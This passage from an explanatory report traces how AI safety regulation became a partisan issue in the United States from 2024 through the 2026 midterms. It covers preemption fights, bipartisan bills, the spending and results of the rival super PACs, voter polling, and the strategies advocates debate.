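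Few technology leaders followed them at first. The New York Review of Books wrote in 2024 that Trump's supporters were still a minority of the industry's elite. Most of these supporters had opposed Trump in the past, although Andreessen and David Sacks had both backed the Republican nominee, Mitt Romney, in 2012. They gained influence after the election, when Trump made Sacks his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency and gave technology investors a large say over AI policy.

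### Vance in Paris, Sacks against Anthropic

Vice President JD Vance set the new administration's tone in February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris. He warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025). He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago". He also mocked a speech Kamala Harris had given at the time of that earlier summit. In remarks quoted by The Journal, he said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

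Vance also promised that no one would turn American AI into a tool for "authoritarian censorship", according to TheWrap's *JD Vance Says AI Will Never Replace Humans*. He had thus grouped safety with European regulation, censorship and the 2024 Democratic candidate, and set them all against growth.

Sacks blamed Anthropic in particular. In October 2025 Jack Clark, the company's head of policy, published an essay about being "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. Sacks replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that hurt startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Crypto News Navigator's *OpenAI aligns with Trump while Anthropic fights regulation* also quotes him accusing Anthropic of promoting "the Left's vision of AI regulation".

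Clark called the attack "perplexing" and told Bloomberg that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). A week later, Dario Amodei published a rebuttal in which he agreed with Vance's recent comments on AI (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and a major Democratic donor, also defended the company, which probably made it harder for Anthropic to look nonpartisan.

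The charge of regulatory capture doesn't fit Anthropic's record well. In 2023 Clark had opposed licensing, the policy most open to that charge, because it "looks like picking winners". California's SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed, hardly affects startups. Sacks had a stronger argument that if dozens of states pass different AI laws, only large companies can afford the lawyers needed to comply with them all.

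### Did the field have too few Republican contacts?

If the main cause was the shortage of conservatives in the field, we would expect Republican offices to have heard about AI safety late, secondhand or not at all.

In Congress, though, AI safety involved both parties. By the fall of 2025, Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The Heritage Foundation, a prominent conservative think tank, had also recruited Horizon fellows. In 2023, Senators Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the two Republicans helping to lead the Senate's work on AI, each had a Horizon fellow, though the one in Young's office worked mainly on biosecurity. Mitt Romney said that testimony by Alstott and others had "underscored the fright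 that exists in my soul".

Fifteen placements are too few to prove that Horizon favored either party, but they show that many Republican lawmakers had someone from the network working in their offices. The field lacked influence in the part of the party that was about to take power. Romney was one of Trump's leading Republican critics and left the Senate in January 2025. Trump's AI policy came mostly from investors in the White House and the Commerce Department, where the field's congressional contacts were of little use.

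Fellows also can't replace political allies. They can explain how a model works and help draft a bill, but they can't offer a senator votes or a campaign speech, and they leave after a year or two. A senator who had learned about AI risk from a fellow could still decide that defending Biden's order wasn't worth a fight with Trump.

### Did it matter that a Democrat was in power?

Before Biden's order in October 2023, the leading proposals in the Senate had sponsors from both parties. Nine months later, the Republican platform promised to repeal the order. This timing supports Thierer's view that the order was mainly responsible for the partisan split. The Ipsos poll also supports it, because Republican voters liked many of the order's contents but their leaders rejected it.

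The AI safety field worked with the Biden administration for practical reasons. Few people expected Congress to pass anything soon, and many thought they couldn't wait long. An executive order was the fastest way to get rules, and a president can issue one without votes from the other party. One advocate who lobbied for AI legislation at the time had urged colleagues to insist on sponsors from both parties, and thought that going around Congress made later laws harder to pass. In 2025 the same advocate found Republican staff fairly open to reducing catastrophic risks. The staff were waiting to learn the Trump administration's position.

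Britain had a Conservative government in 2023, when, according to Bordelon, researchers with ties to effective altruism largely dominated the country's work on regulating advanced AI. Rishi Sunak's ministers set up the AI Safety Institute and hosted the summit whose title Vance mocked. The comparison is rough because British Conservatives are more comfortable with regulation than Republicans are, but it suggests that a field with few conservative members can work with conservatives who are in office and interested. If a Republican had won in 2020 and issued a similar order, Democrats might have been suspicious instead.

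But the order doesn't fully explain the shift. Trump had repealed it nine months before Sacks attacked Anthropic, so it no longer restricted anyone by then, and someone must have kept the argument going after the repeal.

### Who gained from the label?

Technology investors had an interest in portraying AI safety as a Democratic cause, because the industry has fewer Republican lawmakers to persuade if they already associate safety rules with Democrats. Andreessen Horowitz has given $50 million to Leading the Future, a network that opposes strict AI regulation, and the firm and its founders have given a total of $12 million to Trump's super PAC, according to Common Dreams.

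Yet labeling AI safety a Democratic cause doesn't clearly help the AI industry. Leading the Future supports candidates of both parties, presumably because its donors want both to leave AI alone. Being seen as a Democratic cause would give Democrats a new reason to support AI safety, and they run California and New York, where much of the industry is. The label helps the industry mainly when a Republican White House makes the decisions, as it did in 2025. Andreessen had also been denouncing AI safety for months before he endorsed Trump, so he probably believes what he says as well as profiting from it.

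Financial interest also doesn't explain why Sacks attacked effective altruists so often. Leicht finds this odd because they are "perhaps the least left-aligned, most pro-technology camp" among the tech right's opponents. People who want to protect jobs from AI, or children from chatbots, are often much more hostile to the technology. Leicht accepts that old Silicon Valley feuds and the safety movement's mistakes, including some hasty political alliances, are part of the explanation. But he thinks people underrate a third reason, which is that attacking the safety camp does Sacks no political harm inside his own party.

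In Leicht's account, the tech right is weaker than it looks. It brings Trump expertise, money and business connections but very few voters, most of them in California, which Republicans won't win. Other parts of the coalition, such as Christian conservatives, can threaten to stay home on election day. The tech right therefore does best on subjects that most voters ignore, and has to avoid fights with Republicans who have more support. Some of those Republicans care a great deal about jobs and children's mental health, and powerful lawmakers would question Sacks's place in the White House if he dismissed those concerns. He can dismiss fears about advanced AI without retaliation because, Leicht writes, there are no effective altruists among Republican politicians and no "AI safety senators".

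His account gets some support from a 2025 bill by Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana. Banks proposed giving American customers priority over foreign ones for the best AI chips, which went against the administration's policy of selling them widely abroad. The Washington Examiner's article on Horizon discussed at length whether a fellow in Banks's office had shaped the bill, and noted that effective altruists favor chip controls. Republicans who disliked the bill could more safely blame the fellow than Banks himself.

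Sacks also had a simpler motive for targeting Anthropic, which was supporting state laws he wanted to stop. That motive doesn't explain Sacks's complaints about effective altruists in general, which Leicht's argument explains better. If Leicht is right, having so few conservatives hurt the field more by making it a safe target once it had enemies in the White House than by keeping its proposals out of Republican offices.

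## How has AI safety sought support in both parties since 2025?

Since 2025, AI safety groups have had most of their bipartisan success in stopping Congress from overriding state AI laws. They have found it much harder to unite the parties behind a federal safety law, and Congress had not passed one by early December 2026. Democrats won both houses of Congress that November, which helped supporters of regulation but also gave them a reason to stop seeking Republican support.

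### The ban on state AI laws

In 2025 House Republicans passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of the "One Big Beautiful Bill", President Trump's main tax and spending package. They were using a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by a simple majority, without Democratic votes, but only if everything in the bill concerns spending or revenue. Supporters of the ban, led in the Senate by Ted Cruz, therefore tied it to broadband funding, as Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) explains. The bill offered states $500 million for AI development but excluded states that heavily regulated AI companies. Democrats argued that the wording would also let the Commerce Department take back part of the $42.45 billion in an existing broadband program.

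Some lawmakers noticed the clause only after the House had voted. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman, said she would have voted against the bill if she had known. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, feared the ban would undo a law her legislature had just passed to protect children, and the legislature would not meet again for two years. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes an alliance that ranged from Bernie Sanders and union leaders to religious conservatives and Steve Bannon. Seventeen Republican governors wrote that they supported "American AI dominance" but could not support taking away states' power to protect their citizens.

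These opponents had different reasons. Paxton was concerned about children and Greene about states' rights, while some evangelicals objected to any machine that might take humanity's special place in creation. Few seem to have been concerned mainly about human extinction. AI safety groups joined the alliance because they were winning laws only in state legislatures.

Cruz tried to save the ban by negotiating with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee. They agreed to shorten it to five years and add exemptions, but the deal collapsed after Bannon and others complained to her office. Blackburn and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, then proposed removing the ban from the bill, and the Senate agreed, 99 to 1.

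That margin exaggerates the opposition, since nearly all of the ban's supporters must have voted against it once they knew they would lose. The outcome depended on a few Republicans. Their party held 53 seats, so four defectors were enough if every Democrat opposed the ban. Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson had already rebelled, and Blackburn was the fourth. Pressure from populists probably affected the result more than anything AI safety researchers had written.

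### Later attempts at preemption

Republican leaders next considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill, but gave up in December 2025 because Democrats and several Republican lawmakers and governors opposed it. Trump instead signed an executive order on December 11 that directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also denied some leftover broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws.

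Only Congress, not the president, can override state laws, as Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump's national AI standard* (2026) points out. The order therefore asked two White House officials to draft a law that would leave alone state rules on child safety, data center infrastructure and the government's own use of AI. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, still insisted that his state would keep regulating AI, according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026).

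The exemption for child safety may have been meant to split the alliance that had won in the Senate. By March 2026 the White House and House Republicans were planning to attach preemption to a package of bills on children's online safety, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*. Supporters of those bills would then have had to accept preemption or vote against the whole package.

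None of this had become law by late November, but the administration may not need a new law to discourage states from regulating AI. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law, and the state replaced it before any court ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes a privacy group's complaint that the replacement dropped "many important safety and testing requirements."

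### The superintelligence statement and the bipartisan bills

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the 2023 pause letter, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Signers included the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Bannon, Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser.

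People with so little in common could sign the statement partly because it was short and didn't name an agency, a penalty or a way to check that companies were obeying. A bill has to specify those details, and libertarians, liberals and populists are most likely to disagree about them.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had jointly proposed licensing AI developers in 2023. In September 2025 they introduced a bill that would require developers to submit their most advanced systems to a Department of Energy testing program before release, or pay at least $1 million a day. They also proposed keeping AI companion chatbots away from minors. Hawley's positions changed little after Trump took office, so his party's hostility to Biden's executive order on AI had not put every Republican off the subject.

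In June 2026, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, tried to strike a bargain with the industry by releasing a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a safety plan and let licensed outside auditors check their compliance every six months. They would face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. Both the audits and the daily fines go further than California's SB 53. In return, the draft would bar states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models, though states could still regulate how people use them.

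Two more members of each party supported the draft, as did two technology trade groups. Unions and consumer groups opposed it. The leaders of the House Democrats' commission on AI also opposed it, saying it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (quoted in Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*).

AI safety advocates disagreed about whether the bargain was worth it. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called restricting state lawmakers "a generational mistake," according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. His group also ran ads against Trahan. In *The Flood*, Leicht complains that the campaign ignored the draft's safety rules and linked preemption to murders and school shootings. One ad ended with a candlelight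 vigil for dead children. Leicht says he liked the draft but doubts it could have passed.

The sponsors split the draft into separate bills so that each could go to the right committee. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July. Its preemption clause was narrower and covered only new state obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and possibly a floor vote on a combined package in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

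After the midterms, Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which states could have stricter rules than the federal government but not weaker ones, as with the minimum wage. Her rewrite also added audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan might go ahead without him.

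### How the super PACs work

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI regulation in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future wants a light federal standard in place of state laws, while Public First wants stricter rules. Both follow a model that the cryptocurrency industry tested in 2024 with a super PAC called Fairshake. Donors build a very large fund, and the group spends it to punish candidates who oppose its policies and reward possible allies in either party. Even legislators who are never targeted may avoid the subject because the fund exists.

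Each network has separate committees for Democrats and Republicans, so the same donors can send opposite messages. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video ad campaigns. In one, Leading the Future's Democratic committee praised Ben McAdams of Utah because he had "fought back against MAGA". Another ad called Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future's Republican committee had launched its campaign for Gober in December 2025 with an ad that didn't mention AI (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*).

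Carson and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, founded the Public First network. Its side also runs ads about subjects other than AI. One AI-funded ad described in the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) quotes Trump's praise for Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican whom Public First backed. Because ads on both sides often leave AI out, a candidate's victory is weak evidence of whether voters liked the donors' AI policy.

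Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* puts Leading the Future's funds at $125 million, from donors including Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First's nonprofit arm had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given on the condition that its money not go to elections. The condition may not matter much, because using Anthropic's money for lobbying frees up other donors' money for campaigns.

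Most of the figures in this table come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published just after the election.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Light federal rules that replace state laws | Stricter regulation |
| Best-known backers | Brockman, Andreessen, Horowitz | Anthropic, Dario Amodei |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
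| Candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, including some who had hardly said anything about AI, so its better record doesn't mean that voters preferred its position. Sledge calculates that by late October, only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

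### Bores and the midterms

Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, was the first candidate Leading the Future attacked. Weigel (2025) reports in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that Bores was far from leading the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan when the group targeted him in November 2025, and that the attention helped him. Public First then spent nearly twice as much supporting him as Leading the Future spent opposing him. He lost in June to Micah Lasher, whom Leicht describes as the presumptive nominee from the start.

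It is hard to say what either side's spending achieved. Leading the Future can claim that it defeated the industry's best-known critic, but Lasher might have won anyway. Public First showed that a candidate who angers the industry will have support, though its candidate still lost. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) quotes Bores as saying that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI."

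Leading the Future also lost some of its support because of the attack. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the group had named, said in October that he wouldn't give again, a setback for a super PAC that wants influence in both parties.

In November Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. The winners included Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law. Public First had helped both. The Republicans it supported did worse, and several lost, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. Maloy, who has introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear risks, was one who won. The losses may only reflect a bad year for Republicans, but they leave the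 network with fewer allies in that party than it had spent money to elect.

Leading the Future's largest reported failure was in South Carolina, where it and a closely linked super PAC spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator who lost in a state Trump had carried by 18 points. Some of the winners it backed may also disappoint it, since campaign money seems to buy a hearing from politicians more reliably than their agreement. It spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then came out in favor of state AI regulation. McAdams, one of its main beneficiaries, wants "federal guardrails".

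### What Republican and Democratic voters think

In a Pew survey from November 2025, nearly identical shares of Republicans and Democrats said they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, as Gold reports. Voters in the two parties differ more on regulation. In an Annenberg survey from early 2026, 77 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

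The gap between the parties is the same size on data centers. In August 2026, 76 percent of Democrats, 67 percent of independents and 52 percent of Republicans opposed building them in their own communities, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. A Republican politician who supports regulation or opposes a data center therefore has only a small majority of Republican voters on their side.

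Voters can dislike data centers without being concerned about AI safety. When the same researchers asked people why they opposed data centers, 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent utility bills. Only 13 percent expressed a general distrust of AI or the industry. A rule that made data centers pay for their own electricity would satisfy many of these people but do nothing about catastrophic risk.

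The midterms are also a poor measure of how much voters care. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent said data centers and AI were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The survey researchers found that opponents of data centers were more likely to support Democrats even after adjusting for party and ideology. But people may have disliked data centers partly because they had already turned against Trump, who promoted the centers. In a Wisconsin poll before the election, voters ranked the cost of living, immigration and the economy above data centers, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

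### How a quiet issue becomes a party fight

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper uses the term "quiet politics" for decisions that most voters ignore. Specialists, lobbyists and committee staff settle the details of these decisions, and legislators can work with the other party at little risk. AI safety was like this in 2023, when fellows and think tanks could brief Republican and Democratic senators on the same proposals.

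An issue can stop being quiet when a proposal threatens someone's profits or a dramatic event gets voters' attention. Affected companies start spending money, and candidates look for ways to use the issue against their opponents. Party leaders take sides, and many voters adopt the position of the leaders they trust. Eventually, a legislator who agrees with the other party on the issue has to worry about a primary challenger.

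AI has gone through only part of this process. Companies and donors are spending heavily, and Democrats ran against the industry in 2026. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, describes candidates in Texas, Ohio, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania who won after campaigning against data centers. But most Republican voters haven't followed Trump on AI. The article quotes one Republican lobbyist who said that the party's message about beating China "did not resonate at all in places that it really needed to."

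Republican leaders could respond by moving toward their voters, as some tried to do before the election. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, had promised to make his state the "epicenter of AI development" but later said it would stop issuing permits for new data centers. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that he lost anyway. Other Republicans could conclude that he switched too late or that switching doesn't help. Republican leaders could also try to avoid the subject. Leicht says congressional leaders were already telling members not to take a stand on AI, because the super PACs turned every race they entered into a fight about it.

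### Keep to one issue

One response to polarization is for AI safety advocates to talk only about AI safety. The essay *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* describes a hypothetical astronomer who warns that an asteroid may hit Earth and, between television appearances, posts constantly about zoning reform. She may be right about zoning, but her posts make people doubt that she believes in the asteroid. The essay argues that AI safety has to be political, since it involves asking governments to regulate powerful companies, but that advocates should avoid "hobby politics", meaning subjects such as immigration or the Middle East that have no bearing on AI risk.

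The essay's main evidence is climate change. The cause should have appealed to everyone, but activists' solutions threatened certain industries and resembled what the left already wanted. Those industries spent decades presenting climate policy as left-wing, and activists made this easier by speaking out on many other causes. So that AI safety avoids the same outcome, the essay recommends that its organizations take no position on unrelated issues, that their public representatives stay quiet about other causes, and that the field seek out champions in both parties.

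This advice requires little sacrifice and is probably right, but it would have made only a small difference so far. Even if researchers had said nothing about zoning, Republicans would still have disliked Biden's executive order and investors would still have attacked the field. The climate comparison supports this, because according to the essay, the industries would have attacked the activists however disciplined they were.

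Keeping to one issue also makes it harder to build alliances. The groups that defeated the ban on state laws wanted to protect children, workers and states' rights, and they had little reason to help an organization that refused to discuss those things. Americans for Responsible Innovation can't campaign on school shootings while keeping strictly to catastrophic risk.

### Ally with populists

The vote in July 2025 is the best evidence for working with populists. Defeating the ban required Republican defectors, and Bannon could pressure Republican senators in a way no AI safety researcher could. The alliance helped again that December, when opposition from both parties kept preemption out of the defense bill.

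Leicht objects that such an alliance is good at blocking laws but bad at passing them. Its members agree that Congress shouldn't override the states, but unions and child safety groups would gain little from a bill that gave up state laws in return for audits of frontier models. An AI safety group that accepted the deal would risk losing them as allies. He also worries that legislators who want to reduce catastrophic risk but disagree with the alliance on other matters may decide to leave AI alone after seeing ads against Trahan.

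Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies were betting that rising public concern would get them a better deal if they waited. They have been partly right so far. Five months after the first draft, Trahan was offering to let states keep stricter laws. But she made the offer after her party had won the House, and she may lose the bill's Republican sponsor because of it. A stronger bill that only one party supports isn't clearly better for AI safety than a weaker one that could pass.

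The alliance also depends on which powers states would lose. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, wants states to keep power over deepfakes, fraud and children's safety but thinks the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He still opposed a three-year freeze on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI," according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Republicans like him might accept a federal safety law if it left most other powers to the states.

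Leicht would prefer many more AI safety organizations with different politics to a single alliance. A national security hawk could then hear the argument from other hawks, and a left-wing populist could hear it from a group with no ties to AI companies. Opponents would also find it harder to attack the field as one network. He expects AI company employees to have a lot of money to donate once their companies go public, and thinks that sending it all through a few groups would provoke a backlash. Nobody has tried this approach on a large scale, so the evidence for it is mostly the poor return on what both networks spent on Bores.

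### Work through one party

Other people think AI safety should join the left. A commenter on the asteroid essay argues that AI safety researchers' dislike of the left made them trust business too much, so they took jobs at AI companies and helped start a race. The commenter says the right offers only industry and war, while the left already wants to restrain AI. The essay's author replies that much of the left thinks AI is a scam that doesn't work, which is a poor basis for an alliance with people who fear AI will be too capable. The author also names Republicans who have shown serious concern, including Hawley, Blackburn and DeSantis.

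The reply about the left has looked weaker since the midterms. In his victory speech, the Georgia senator Jon Ossoff, a possible presidential candidate, talked about "tech titans" who build bunkers while warning that AI could cause human extinction. In September, 107 House Democrats had asked the Speaker to cancel a recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards. Leicht prefers a broader approach but takes seriously the argument that Democrats will drive technology regulation whatever AI safety groups do, and that they can't win elections against unions, child safety groups and public opinion.

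Some House members still appear to want to work across party lines on AI safety. Two Democrats and one Republican, Nathaniel Moran of Texas, chair a new House caucus on the issue, which has more than two dozen members.

AI safety advocates may need support from both parties because Democrats can't pass a federal law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so all 56 Democrats would still need four Republicans to join them. Trump could then veto the bill, and overriding him would take at least 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republicans in the House. Leading the Future therefore needs far fewer allies to block a bill than Public First needs to pass one.

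Republicans also need Democratic votes to get preemption of state AI laws through a Democratic House, which protects the states. California, New York and Illinois already have laws on frontier AI safety, and Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November. For the next two years, a strategy that relies on Democrats is more likely to produce new laws in those states than in Congress.
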